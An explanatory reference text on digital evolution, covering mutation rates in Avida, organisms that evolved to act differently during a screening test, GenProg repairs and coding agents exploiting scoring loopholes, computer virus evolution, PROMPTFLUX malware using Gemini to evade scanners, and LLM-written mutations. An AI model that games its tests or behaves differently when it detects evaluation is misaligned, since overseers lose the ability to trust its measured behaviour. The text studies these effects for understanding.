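Researchers first looked for the best fixed mutation rate. They evolved populations of 3,600 organisms, each with 100 instructions, for about 15,000 generations at one of 15 rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per copy. Across 50 runs at each rate, final fitness was highest at about 4.64 mutations per copy. They then let the rate evolve, starting from either 10 or 0.001. Both sets of populations ended up with rates far below 4.64, and those that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down.

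| Mutation rate | Average final fitness, as a power of ten |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 14.45 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

The fitness values are relative to the ancestor's, so populations whose mutation rates could evolve ended up billions of times less fit than those fixed at the best rate. The values are so large because each of the 77 rewarded logic functions doubled the processor speed of an organism that performed it.

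To find out why the rates fell, the group ran competitions between organisms that differed only in mutation rate. Organisms that never mutated drove those with the best long-term rate extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations. Organisms with rates of 1 or 2.15 also won every time, in fewer than 800 generations.

The growth formula helps explain this. If half of all mutations are harmless, a type with 4.64 mutations per copy produces about 10% (e^(−2.32)) as many undamaged offspring as a type that never mutates. It has this disadvantage in every generation, while a useful mutation may take hundreds of generations to appear. By then, types that copy more accurately may have replaced the high-mutation type.

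Clune and colleagues suspected that the length of this wait was the main problem, so they built a simpler version of Avida in which they could control the wait. Genomes had ten positions with two possible instructions, and fitness depended only on how many of each a genome contained. The favoured instruction changed every 300 generations. When each step towards the newly favoured instruction raised fitness, populations evolved mutation rates close to the best one. But when populations had to pass through several low-fitness combinations to reach a better one, they evolved rates that were far too low.

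In another test, the group started one organism with the best mutation rate on the far side of such a gap, so that its type did not have to wait for a useful mutation. Organisms with a quarter of the best rate took over in 24 of 250 runs when all the organisms had to wait, but in none when the best-rate type had this head start. The process also reinforces itself, because a lower mutation rate makes the next useful mutation rarer, which gives organisms that copy themselves even more accurately longer to spread.

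Accurate copying took no extra time or energy in these experiments, whereas living things need both to copy accurately. Clune and colleagues expect this to keep mutation rates higher in living things, but near the best rate for adaptation only by coincidence. The experiments also made it easier for the best rate to evolve, because the organisms reproduced without sex. Sexual reproduction can separate a gene that raises the mutation rate from the useful mutations it has produced.

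### Processor time and genome length

Whether a longer genome is an advantage depends largely on how a system allocates processor time. In Tierra, Ray could favour short or long genomes by changing how much processor time an organism received for its length. If every organism receives the same amount, halving a genome roughly doubles the rate of copying, because there is half as much to copy. If processor time grows with the square of the length, a program twice as long copies itself about twice as fast.

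In an Avida experiment, Ofria and colleagues moved organisms that had evolved in an environment with many rewarded calculations to one with no rewards and equal processor time for every organism. The genomes shrank as they lost code that had become useless, and copying became faster. The researchers compare this to a test-tube experiment in which RNA molecules that only had to reproduce shrank to a seventh of their original length.

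In the other experiment, processor time increased with genome length, so organisms with the same abilities were equally fit at any length, apart from the effect of mutations. The group started 100 populations from a 20-instruction ancestor in each of three environments, which rewarded 0, 10 and 78 operations. Genomes grew longer in the environments that rewarded more operations. Nobody rewarded length for its own sake, but as *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015) points out, a genome has to be long enough to hold the instructions for a calculation. The genomes grew even though longer ones have more places where harmful mutations can occur.

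Experimenters don't fully control how often genomes change length, either, because this depends partly on the organisms' own code. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) describes organisms that divide in the wrong place, which usually produces one genome that is too long and another that is too short. Most of the time neither works, but occasionally one can reproduce and passes on its new length. Ofria and Wilke explain that Avida can be set to discard offspring that differ from their parents because of errors like this.

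### Selected, carried along or lucky

A trait can also spread without helping the programs that have it. Offspring in an asexual population inherit the whole genome, so a useless or slightly harmful mutation can spread alongside a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. Traits can also spread by chance, because organisms overwrite one another more or less at random. Ofria and Wilke report that when each newborn replaces a random organism, about half of all organisms die before they have any offspring. In a population of 3,600, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 3,600 chance of eventually taking over, but so many of these mutations arise that some do.

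A trait's appearance is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it. In Nelson and Sanford's runs without rewards, for example, most of the logic operations arose by mutation alone. The evidence is stronger if the same trait takes over in many independent populations, as low mutation rates did in Clune and colleagues' experiments, because chance alone would rarely produce the same result every time. But repetition doesn't rule out hitchhiking, since two traits may regularly arise together.

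A more direct test is to reverse the mutation behind a trait and let the altered and unaltered organisms compete. The competition must happen under the conditions in which the trait evolved. Avida can run an organism alone in a test environment and measure how fast it copies itself, but every robust strain in Wilke's 12 pairs would have looked inferior by that measure. Their advantage appeared only when whole populations competed at a high mutation rate. Ofria and Wilke add that the test environment leaves out interactions with other organisms and doesn't properly reflect limited resources.

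Researchers can also design an experiment with only one possible cause at work, as Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria did with programs that destroy themselves to benefit their relatives. Biologists had suggested other origins for such behaviour in single-celled organisms, such as a common malfunction or hitchhiking on a very useful mutation. The Avida result shows that these explanations are unnecessary in principle, but it doesn't establish which explanation is correct for any particular microbe.

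In the doubled genomes that Lehman and colleagues describe, the extra copy instruction that caused the doubling also made the copying loop check for the end of the genome half as often. The extra length may have been useful, or it may have spread only because it came with a faster loop. To test this, a researcher could keep the new loop, trim the genome to an even length near the original 50 instructions, and let the short and long versions compete.

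## What happened when experimenters tried to stop a trait from evolving?

Charles Ofria once tried to stop the organisms in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, the attempt grew out of research on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Ofria wanted to study mutational robustness separately from the speed organisms gained by performing rewarded calculations, so he had to hold copying speed constant.

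He did this with a screen, a test that removes some variants from a population. Avida paused whenever a mutation occurred and ran the mutant alone in a test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the rest, including mutants that didn't copy themselves at all during the test.

### Stopping during the test

Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but later they rose. He discovered that the test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers, whereas the numbers in the live population varied. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. They looked sterile in the test, so the screen let them through, and in the population they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

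In Zimmer's slightly different account in Discover (2005), the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, and nothing indicates that they stopped copying themselves. Either behaviour would pass the screen, because an organism that ignores its inputs earns no rewards and copies itself at its basic speed, while one that halts has a measured speed of zero. Neither account gives the genome of such an organism, so it isn't clear which behaviour evolved, or whether both did.

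The organisms didn't need any intention to deceive, although both accounts describe them as playing dead. The screen deleted mutants that were faster when tested with one particular set of numbers. It missed faster mutants whose code happened to run differently with those numbers, which requires only an instruction whose result depends on the input. The descendants of those mutants took over.

The response didn't have to be precise, either. Suppose an organism halts whenever certain bits of its input match the test's number, and those bits are random in the live population. It always halts in the test, but in the population it halts by mistake half the time if it checks one bit, a quarter of the time if it checks two, and about 3% of the time if it checks five. A mutant that would otherwise copy itself twice as fast as its rivals has no advantage with a one-bit check, but is still 1.5 times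 as fast with a two-bit check. After that, selection can favour a more accurate check one bit at a time. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has published how the organisms' check worked.

Once one mutant had passed the test by halting, its descendants may also have passed more easily. A parent that halted had a speed of zero in the test, and so did any offspring that inherited the halting code intact. If Avida compared those two results, any further improvement in the offspring would have passed.

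### Passing by chance

Ofria next drew the test's inputs at random from the same distribution as the live population's, so the inputs no longer indicated whether an organism was in the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose.

The organisms now only sometimes performed the calculations that sped up replication. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a calculation half the time. It has a 50% chance of not performing the calculation during the test, and if it survives, it can use the calculation to replicate faster in the population. The random inputs could have supplied the randomness, because an organism that performs a calculation only when a certain input bit is 1 does so about half the time.

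In another of the collection's cases, randomising the inputs was enough to solve the problem. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were evolving simulated neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks evolved to score highly while ignoring almost all of their sensory input. They could do this because food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had last happened. The problem disappeared when the researchers randomised the order. Guessing didn't help these networks because they needed the right answer every time to score well, whereas Ofria's organisms could pass a test by luck once and benefit for the rest of their lives.

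### How much do more tests help?

An obvious response to luck is to test each mutant several times. The following model is this reference's own and leaves out most of Avida's details. Suppose a mutant shows a banned trait with probability q on any one occasion. It faces k independent tests, and the experimenter removes it if the trait appears in any of them. Its chance of passing them all is (1 − q)^k. If it passes, it benefits from the trait on a fraction q of occasions, and the model assumes that its chance of spreading is proportional to that benefit. Its chance of passing and then spreading is therefore proportional to

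q(1 − q)^k

A mutant that always shows the trait never passes, and one that never shows it gains nothing. The expression is largest when q = 1/(k + 1).

| Tests (k) | Most successful q | Chance of passing | Value of q(1 − q)^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 42% | 0.105 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 39% | 0.039 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 37% | 0.0037 |

More tests let fewer mutants with the trait through, but they don't stop all of them. As tests are added, the most successful mutants are those that show the trait less often. Even a rarely used trait can help, because if it doubles copying speed, a mutant that shows it a tenth of the time copies itself about 10% faster on average. At that rate, its descendants would grow from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in about 72 generations.

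These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Ofria's first organisms always halted when they received the fixed input numbers, so nine tests with those same numbers would have been no better than one.

The model also assumes that the experimenter tests a mutant once, when it first appears, and that its exact copies then spread without further testing. Testing every newborn would be much more effective. Suppose the trait makes an organism 1 + g times as fast whenever it uses it. The growth of its type relative to its rivals is then

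(1 + gq)(1 − q)^k

This never exceeds 1 if k is at least g. One test per birth is therefore enough to stop a trait that doubles copying speed (g = 1). Stopping a trait that multiplies speed by 32, as the reward for EQU can, would take 31 tests per birth. Ofria's screen tested only mutants, but many newborns are mutants at high mutation rates, so it probably fell between these two cases.

### Measuring speed in the live population

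In 2005, Ofria told Discover that he could control anything he wanted in Avida, "except I can't get them to stop adapting." Lehman and colleagues later reported that he eventually found a way. He tracked replication rates along each lineage, and the system removed in real time any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

This method left no separate test for an organism to respond to. Luck was also less useful, because an organism that copied itself slowly at first would be detected as soon as it sped up. An organism could avoid removal by never copying itself faster than its ancestors, but then it lacked the trait Ofria was trying to exclude. It could still become more robust, which was what he wanted to study. The method requires a record of every organism's ancestry and copying speed, which Avida can provide.

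The case has clear limits as evidence. Ofria ran the experiment and described it first-hand, and Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as fact-checked. But neither account includes the number of populations he ran, the number that got past each screen, or the time this took. Both accounts also come from Ofria, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The collection by Lehman and colleagues also can't show how often selection gets past a test. They asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions, and chose the ones they considered the greatest hits. Researchers whose screens had worked as planned had no surprising story to send. Lehman and colleagues think badly chosen measures are probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises researchers, but they base this on experience rather than a count.

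Ofria's case is better evidence that such evasion is possible, because each step needs only mutation and selection. To find out how common evasion is, a researcher could run many populations under each of Ofria's three screens and compare them with unscreened populations.

The Avida team also published a controlled experiment that prevented harmful mutations instead of beneficial ones (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*). The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness, because a few of the harmful mutations made later improvements possible, as one did on the way to EQU. Most of the excluded mutations would have died out anyway, so selection only weakly favored organisms that could evade the restriction.

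### Halting early in the Z80 soup

Programs in Cicala and colleagues' experiment also evolved to behave differently during a test, and this case comes with published counts. The polynomial test, which the researchers call validation, used three different inputs. A program that passed then interacted with probability

1 − Ck/B

Here C is the strength of a penalty on running time, and B is the limit of 512 instructions per run. The symbol k, which was the number of tests in the model above, is now the average number of instructions the program executed in its three validation runs. At the strongest penalty, C = 0.7, a program that used all 512 instructions interacted with probability 0.3, the same as one that failed. A program that used 55 instructions interacted with probability 0.92.

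The researchers tested whether the penalty would make programs more efficient, and it did. As the penalty increased, programs executed fewer instructions (rank correlation −0.61) because they evolved to halt as soon as they had an answer.

In a minority of runs, some programs halted during validation but kept running during interactions. This was possible because the processor's register D held the input, a number from 0 to 15, during validation but always started at zero during interactions. A program that halted only when D was not zero could therefore stop early for 15 of the 16 possible inputs and still keep running when it interacted with a partner.

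Some programs used the same difference to skip copying themselves during validation. Copying took 32 to 46 instructions and served no purpose there, because the system discarded the half of memory that held the copy. In two of the programs the group analysed, the bytes of the copy instruction were part of a longer instruction that loaded a number. During validation, the processor normally read those bytes as part of an address and copied nothing. When D was zero, the processor jumped to one byte into the longer instruction and read the same bytes as a command to copy. One of these programs calculated n² and needed about 26 instructions on average. Another program that copied itself every time needed 55 for the simpler task of calculating 2n.

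Unlike Ofria's organisms, these programs weren't concealing a trait that the researchers wanted to remove. The penalty applied only to running time during validation, not to replication during interactions, and the programs still solved the task. Skipping a useless copy did save running time, although the researchers had not planned for programs to save it this way. In both cases, an input differed between the test and normal conditions, so code could evolve to run differently in each.

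The evidence comes from 800 runs, 100 at each of eight penalties from 0 to 0.7. Conditional halting became more common as the penalty increased, but the rank correlation was weak (0.21). To measure conditional halting, the group selected programs that gave the right answer for one input, then ran each program once with that input in register D and once with zero there.

This method could also count some programs by accident. On the Z80, a common loop repeats 256 times if its counter starts at zero, which can use up the limit of 512 instructions. A program that uses its input as the counter might therefore fail to halt when the input is zero because of how it multiplies. The increase in the percentage of programs counted as the penalty rises is better evidence than the percentage at any one penalty. The analysed programs show directly how the switch can work.

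### Repairs that passed the tests

The Z80 programs gave correct answers, but software evolved to fix bugs has sometimes passed its tests without giving correct answers. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs. A user writes tests that a correct program should pass, and variants that pass more tests leave more offspring.

Lehman and colleagues describe an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which researchers used GenProg to try to fix a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, but not whether it contained the numbers to be sorted. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

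In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing.

The deletion raised every program's score, so it gave the program responsible no advantage and doesn't show that selection favours deleting files. A single variant broke the measurement, and scores then no longer reflected the quality of the repairs. Returning an empty list is closer to Ofria's case, because a variant that did so scored higher than rivals that still failed the tests. Coding agents that evolve through changes written by language models have also found scoring loopholes.

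GenProg also got around a limit on processor use, which researchers had set to stop programs from running out of control. It evolved programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because sleeping uses no processor time, but never finished. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got working repairs in all of these projects by changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour.

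### When closing one loophole opened another

Changing the score can also create a new loophole. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the successful ones were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving.

Krcah tried to exclude the towers by measuring how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures then scored almost ten times higher than before, again without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole. At the start of the test, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The new score no longer rewarded standing still, but it continued to favor tall creatures.

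William Punch had a similar experience when he worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They used the physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search produced arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, and the next search found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

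## Do computer viruses evolve?

Computer viruses are self-replicating programs that spread on ordinary machines rather than in an experiment. They compete without a fitness function, and antivirus software removes those it detects. They evolve if their copies differ in ways that later copies inherit.

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, traces the name "virus" to 1983, when Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, showed a self-copying program to his class and his adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the term. Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can alter other programs to include a "possibly evolved" copy of itself, so the definition allows for evolution but doesn't require it.

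Spafford found Cohen's formal definition of a virus too broad because it covered every program that could reproduce itself, including compilers and text editors. In the usual, narrower sense, a virus is code that attaches itself to other programs or files and runs when they do. A worm is an independent program that travels between machines over a network. In 1982, two researchers at Xerox described the first worms, which did useful jobs such as shutting off idle workstations. The Internet Worm of November 1988 clogged thousands of machines. Malware is the general term for harmful software, including viruses and most worms.

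Spafford also doubted that viruses reproduce themselves, since the computer does the copying, much as a factory builds a machine from its blueprints. But Tierra's organisms also need a processor to run their copying code.

### The case against

Computer viruses replicate and face selection from antivirus software, but they mostly lack inherited variation. Copying errors are rare, and machine code is so brittle that an error usually leaves the virus unable to spread. Ray wrote that computer viruses and worms were capable of self-replication, "but fortunately, not evolution".

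Spafford reached the same conclusion from the viruses known in the early 1990s. Some had more than a dozen variants, apparently made by programmers to get past antivirus software or cause different damage. Some variants differed by only two or three instructions, while others replicated in a different way. Two strains of a Macintosh virus could combine into a hybrid without anyone's help, but the hybrids usually could not reproduce.

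Spafford thought that someone could conceivably program a virus to evolve. He expected it to be far larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system, so he doubted that it could spread widely enough. His argument depends on the virus containing the code for changing itself. Tierra's ancestor could be short because the simulator supplied the errors. A virus could also stay small if the errors came from the software around it, as they did in Microsoft Word during the 1990s.

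### The case that they could

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) argues that computer viruses could evolve in principle. It distinguishes cryptic variation, which changes only what a virus looks like, from functional variation, which changes what it does. As far as Iliopoulos and his colleagues knew, people had designed all of the more than 700,000 new malicious programs created in 2007. Existing viruses could change their own appearance, but they could change their function only by accident.

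Like Ray, they think random changes to machine code are a poor source of variation. The standard instruction set for PCs tolerates mutations in only a fraction of a percent of the code, while the languages used for digital organisms tolerate several percent to tens of percent. They suggest that for a population to evolve well, between 10% and 40% of mutations should be harmless. A virus might reach that range if it varied by acquiring whole pieces of working software, which would break it less often than changing single instructions at random.

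Iliopoulos and colleagues also think viruses would have enough time to evolve. One laboratory population of *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they estimate that a virus could go through a similar number within weeks. Doing so in three weeks would require a new generation about every minute. A worm that spreads without human help might keep up that rate for a while, but a virus that has to wait for someone to open a file could not. At one generation a day, it would need about 86 years.

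They argued their case without building such a virus or measuring how often borrowed code would be harmless. They reported that self-evolving malware had yet to appear, apart from some failed attempts, and thought it possible that evolution would mostly produce harmless forms.

### Where variants come from

Much of the disagreement disappears once the sources of variation are separate.

| Source of variation | Do later copies inherit the change? | Does it change what the virus does? |
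|---|---|---|
| A programmer edits the virus | Yes | Often |
| The virus re-encodes itself when it copies itself | Not necessarily | No |
| An accident damages the code or mixes it with other code | Yes, if the result still copies itself | Sometimes |
| Regular copying errors, as in Tierra | Yes, if the result still copies itself | Sometimes |

Polymorphic viruses, which re-encode themselves, vary a great deal, but selection can hardly act on this variation. If a virus encrypts each copy with a new random key, the copy resembles its parent no more than it resembles any other member of the population, so the variation fails Godfrey-Smith's test for inheritance. Spafford adds that the pattern of changes is a human product, because a programmer wrote the code that makes them.

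If an accidental change to a virus's code survives copying, it is a mutation in the ordinary sense. Viruses that change this way differ from the programs in Tierra mainly in how often they mutate and how many of the mutations are useful.

### Broken and borrowed macros

The best-documented accidents involve macro viruses. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, and in the mid-1990s many viruses used WordBasic, the macro language of Microsoft Word. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, Chess calls these viruses "mushy" because, unlike machine code, they often survived random damage.

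Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, gives three reasons why damaged macro viruses could still copy themselves. The commands that copied the virus took up only a few lines, so damage usually affected other code, often code that seldom ran. Many virus writers had also set their macros to continue after an error. Finally, virus writers often repeated the copying code in several macros, which Bontchev attributes to laziness rather than foresight.

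The NPAD virus had more than 70 variants, and according to Chess, simple corruption had created virtually all of them. NPAD had about 100 lines, roughly half of which belonged to its payload, the part that does something other than spread. If damage hits one line at random, about half of the damaged copies should still spread. That fraction is above the range that Iliopoulos and colleagues recommend, yet NPAD's variants did not develop new abilities. Robustness lets damaged copies keep spreading, but random damage to a WordBasic program rarely produces a useful new instruction. Chess did not expect macro viruses to evolve through detailed rewriting of their code, as Tierra's programs had.

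Other viruses lost whole macros. Rapi had a bug that made it fail to copy some of its macros when a user saved a document in a particular way. Infected documents originally contained seven macros, but two rounds of losses reduced this to three, and the smaller form was stable. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999) calls such a reduced virus "devolved", and "non-viable" if it can no longer replicate. Rapi's shrinking resembles the shortening of genomes in Tierra, but selection isn't needed to explain it. The bug repeatedly removed the same macros, so the smaller form would have become common even if it spread no faster than the original.

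Antivirus programs also created a new virus by accident. In a case Bontchev describes, a virus called DZT infected a copy of Word that already had an older virus, Concept. One of DZT's two macros replaced a Concept macro with the same name. An antivirus program that knew only Concept then deleted all the macros with Concept's names, including the one from DZT. DZT's other macro remained and could spread by itself.

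Some viruses gained code. A virus called Cebu copied every macro it found in an infected document, so its set of macros could only grow. When one of Bontchev's customers tried to remove it with Microsoft's antivirus tool, which consisted of macros, Cebu copied the tool's macros into his other documents. The CAP virus, written by a 14-year-old in Venezuela, included a safeguard against picking up foreign macros, but a quirk in WordBasic made it fail. CAP needed only its main macro and one of seven others to spread, so it turned up in a huge number of combinations. Bontchev normally counted every distinct set of self-copying macros as a separate virus, but he had to make an exception for CAP.

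### Viruses inside worms

Viruses have also combined with worms by accident. Botezatu (2012), in *Virus infects worm by mistake*, explains that many viruses infect any program file they find, and a worm is a program file. A virus on the same computer as a worm may therefore infect it, and the worm then carries the virus to other machines. The antivirus company Bitdefender found 40,000 of these hybrids among 10 million infected files. In one pair, the worm Rimecud carried the virus Virtob as it spread through file-sharing programs, USB drives and instant messages.

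A hybrid can pass on both programs together, because the worm copies its own infected file. In that respect it resembles a new organism formed from two old ones. But the count of 40,000 files doesn't show how many times hybrids arose. The files could be copies of a few hybrids that spread widely, or the results of thousands of separate infections that spread no further. Bitdefender's estimate of 260,000 hybrids worldwide, in its press release *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012), also assumes that the files the company examined were typical of all malware.

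Botezatu expected the hybrids to do much more damage than either part's creator had intended. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) points out that Bitdefender offered no evidence that a hybrid was more destructive than a separate virus and worm on the same computer. It seems plausible that a virus would travel further with a worm's help, but the worm may gain nothing or even spread less well.

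### Did any variant do better than its parent?

The clearest example came from Word 97, which could not run WordBasic macros but automatically translated them into a new language. When someone opened an infected document in a test version of the program, it translated the Wazzu virus into a form that could spread in Word 97, where the original could not run. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, that one document spread the translated virus worldwide.

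But most translated viruses did not do as well. About a thousand WordBasic viruses existed when Microsoft released Office 97. In *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, Bontchev reports that by June 1998, almost a year and a half later, researchers were reliably finding only five translated ones outside collections. He attributes this partly to slow sales of Office 97 and protections Microsoft had added. Wazzu's success also came from one large change made by Microsoft's conversion software, not from a series of small improvements.

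The evidence for other variants is weaker. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that random damage to the CIH virus produced a version that replicated as before but that most scanners missed. Evading scanners should have been an advantage, but they give no figures for how far this version spread. They also mention thousands of variants created by an error in Word, which shows that many damaged viruses survived but not that any outgrew the original. CAP spread very widely, partly because most antivirus products could not remove it properly for months. Bontchev also credits its ability to run in any language version of Word and its lack of a common symptom of infection, but its original form already had both traits.

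To compare a variant properly with its parent, researchers would need to measure how fast each spreads on similar machines over the same period. Counts of infected files or named variants can't replace this, because they also depend on where a virus started, how long it had been circulating and which versions researchers could recognise.

### Selection for being unrecognised

The advantage of going unrecognised could be very large. Suppose a virus and an altered copy of it spread equally fast, but antivirus software removes half of the original's offspring and none of the altered copy's. The altered type then doubles relative to the original every generation. If it starts as 1 in 1,000, it makes up half the population after about ten generations, compared with 142 for a type with a 5% advantage. The advantage disappears once antivirus companies learn to recognise the new type.

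*Taking the redpill* (2011) describes an attempt to evolve ordinary PC programs. It contrasts the constant selection pressure on malware with its own experiment, which had almost no natural selection.

Selection acts on whatever the test measures, as with Ofria's screen in Avida. A scanner that looks for a comment or a payload favours copies in which an accident has damaged or removed that part. Chess therefore recommends looking for the code that does the copying, because a virus is less likely to survive damage there. In his example, if a widely used scanner recognised only one of DZT's two macros, the complete virus would decline, while a copy that had lost that macro would keep spreading. Chess does not report that this happened.

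People's reactions can also act as selection. Chess imagines a virus that displays a silly message every March, which prompts its victims to install antivirus software. If another program happened to overwrite the macro that displayed the message, the silent version would probably last longer. Selection would then favour less conspicuous viruses, which might or might not be less harmful.

### Authors and viruses as one system

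Although individual viruses seldom change by themselves, malware as a whole has changed a great deal. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares 25 years of this history to ecological succession, in which one community of species gradually replaces another. Among macro viruses, for example, Softpanorama lists Concept as the main problem in June 1996, Wazzu in December 1996 and CAP in June 1997. But succession can occur without descent, which evolution requires, and nothing in this list indicates that CAP descended from Wazzu.

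The case for evolution is stronger if virus authors count as part of the system. An author releases a virus, and antivirus software removes the copies it recognises. The same author or another one then modifies code that still works and releases the new version. Code passes from one version to the next, the versions differ, and some spread better than others. The changes are deliberate, but Godfrey-Smith's conditions don't require variation to be random. *Viruses Are Good for You* draws a related distinction, calling self-reproducing programs "products not of nature but of culture".

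This larger system adapts differently from a population in Avida. An author can change twenty lines at once and test the result privately, so the intermediate versions don't have to spread, whereas in Avida every mutation on the way to EQU had to survive in the population, at least briefly. But most of the adaptation stops when people stop writing viruses. Spafford expected that the several hundred viruses already well established would then keep circulating for many years. They would still replicate and face selection, but new variants would arise only through occasional accidents.

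People also had to adapt Mirai, a worm that infected routers and cameras and caused large internet outages in 2016. Michael Bailey, who studied it at the time, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that people had to do this for each new type of processor, and that AI might now automate the work.

### Malware that calls a language model

In November 2025, Google reported that it had found malware that contacts a language model while it runs. One example, PROMPTFLUX, periodically prompted Google's Gemini model to change the malware's code so that antivirus software would be less likely to recognise it. The program then saved the new version, according to The Hacker News (2025). Journalists soon described such malware as "evolving", as in SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025).

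The changes that PROMPTFLUX requested were cryptic in Iliopoulos and colleagues' sense, because they were meant to alter its appearance but not its function. If each saved version was the starting point for the next, the program had a form of inheritance on a single machine. But the reports don't describe competing lines of descent or a change that helped one line spread more than another. The only sign of selection was human involvement. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the malware's developer kept uploading new versions to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, probably to see whether scanners would detect them. CyberInsider's *PromptFlux malware uses Gemini to rewrite and hide itself in real time* describes the program as apparently experimental.

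Another program, CLOSEDQUORUM, uses language models to choose its actions but not to rewrite its code. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), four commercial models vote on the next step from a fixed menu. Researchers at the security company Cisco Talos confirmed this design by examining the code, but their copy had placeholder access keys and they never saw it operate against a real target. Choosing from a menu can let a program respond to its surroundings, but it contributes to evolution only if the choice changes what later copies inherit.

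The same researchers did find a trait spreading between unrelated programs. They traced a method of interfering with AI-based malware analysis to an instructor who teaches security testing, and it appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers. Malware writers most likely copied it from one another. Language models may also speed up this human part of the process. ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026) describes state-backed groups that used Gemini to write and debug code.

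To show that this kind of malware evolves by itself, researchers would need samples from several generations, a change that descendants kept, and evidence that the change helped them spread. Laboratory work on AI models that copy themselves has come closer to providing such evidence. According to SC Media's *Anthropic researchers demonstrate autonomous AI replication on IoT devices*, the models passed on adaptations as they spread between devices, and their success rates improved over the generations.

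## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

Tierra and Avida use specially designed languages because random changes break almost any program written in an ordinary one. A language model makes this precaution largely unnecessary. It has learned from a large body of existing code, so when a system asks it to modify a program, the result often runs. This makes it practical to evolve programs in Python and other everyday languages.

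*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced the use of language models to write mutations. The group argued that a code-writing model can approximate the changes a human programmer would make, because its training data includes successive versions of programs. Their system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that built simulated walking robots, a task the original model had not seen in training.

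### What is still evolution?

The mutations are no longer random, but Godfrey-Smith's conditions don't require them to be. Programs still inherit from earlier ones because the model starts from an existing program, and some variants still leave more descendants than others.

The language model writes the mutations, and an outside program stores the variants, chooses the parents, sends them to the model and scores the results. Most of these systems are therefore genetic algorithms with a new source of mutations, and the evolving programs don't copy themselves. Short genomes and accurate copying, which spread in Tierra and Avida, have no advantage here unless they raise the score.

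### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, the game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared memory. Earlier researchers had evolved them with random mutations, but most of their methods worked only in small memories. The new experiments used the full memory of 8,000 addresses.

The algorithm, which the group describes as deliberately simple, works in rounds:

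1. Start with one program.
2. Evolve a program that does well against it.
3. Add the winner to the list of opponents, then evolve a new program against the whole list.
4. Repeat step 3, leaving the earlier winners unchanged.

To make a mutation, the system gives the model GPT-4.1 mini a short manual for the game's language and an existing program, and asks for a version that might perform better. It sorts the resulting programs into a grid by how many threads (parallel points of execution) they start and how much memory they use. Each cell keeps only its best program, so a new program competes only with one that behaves similarly. When the group replaced the grid with a single cell, the programs did worse.

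The score rewards programs for surviving and for eliminating opponents. In a battle between two programs, 2 points are spread evenly over 80,000 steps, and the programs still running at each step share that step's points. If one program crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

The group first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 mutations per round.

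| Programs tested | Human-written programs beaten |
|---|---|
| One program from the model, without evolution | 1.7% on average |
| The best of eight such attempts | 22.1% |
| All the evolved programs together | 89.1%, or 96.3% including ties |
| One evolved program | 27.9% on average, including ties |

Evolution's large gain is partly due to having more attempts, since 1,000 mutations are compared with eight samples. The last row shows that most of the evolved programs were specialists that could handle one opponent but few others.

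Facing a growing list of opponents made the programs more robust. The group ran the full algorithm from 96 different human-written programs and tested the winners against 317 human-written programs. On average, later winners beat or tied more of the 317. One program, which the group chose as an example of strong performance, beat about 80% of them.

The winners from the 96 runs also behaved more alike from round to round, as measured by their scores against all 317 opponents. Their code, which the group compared using numerical summaries of the text, did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues liken this to convergent evolution in nature, where unrelated animals evolved eyes through different genetic changes.

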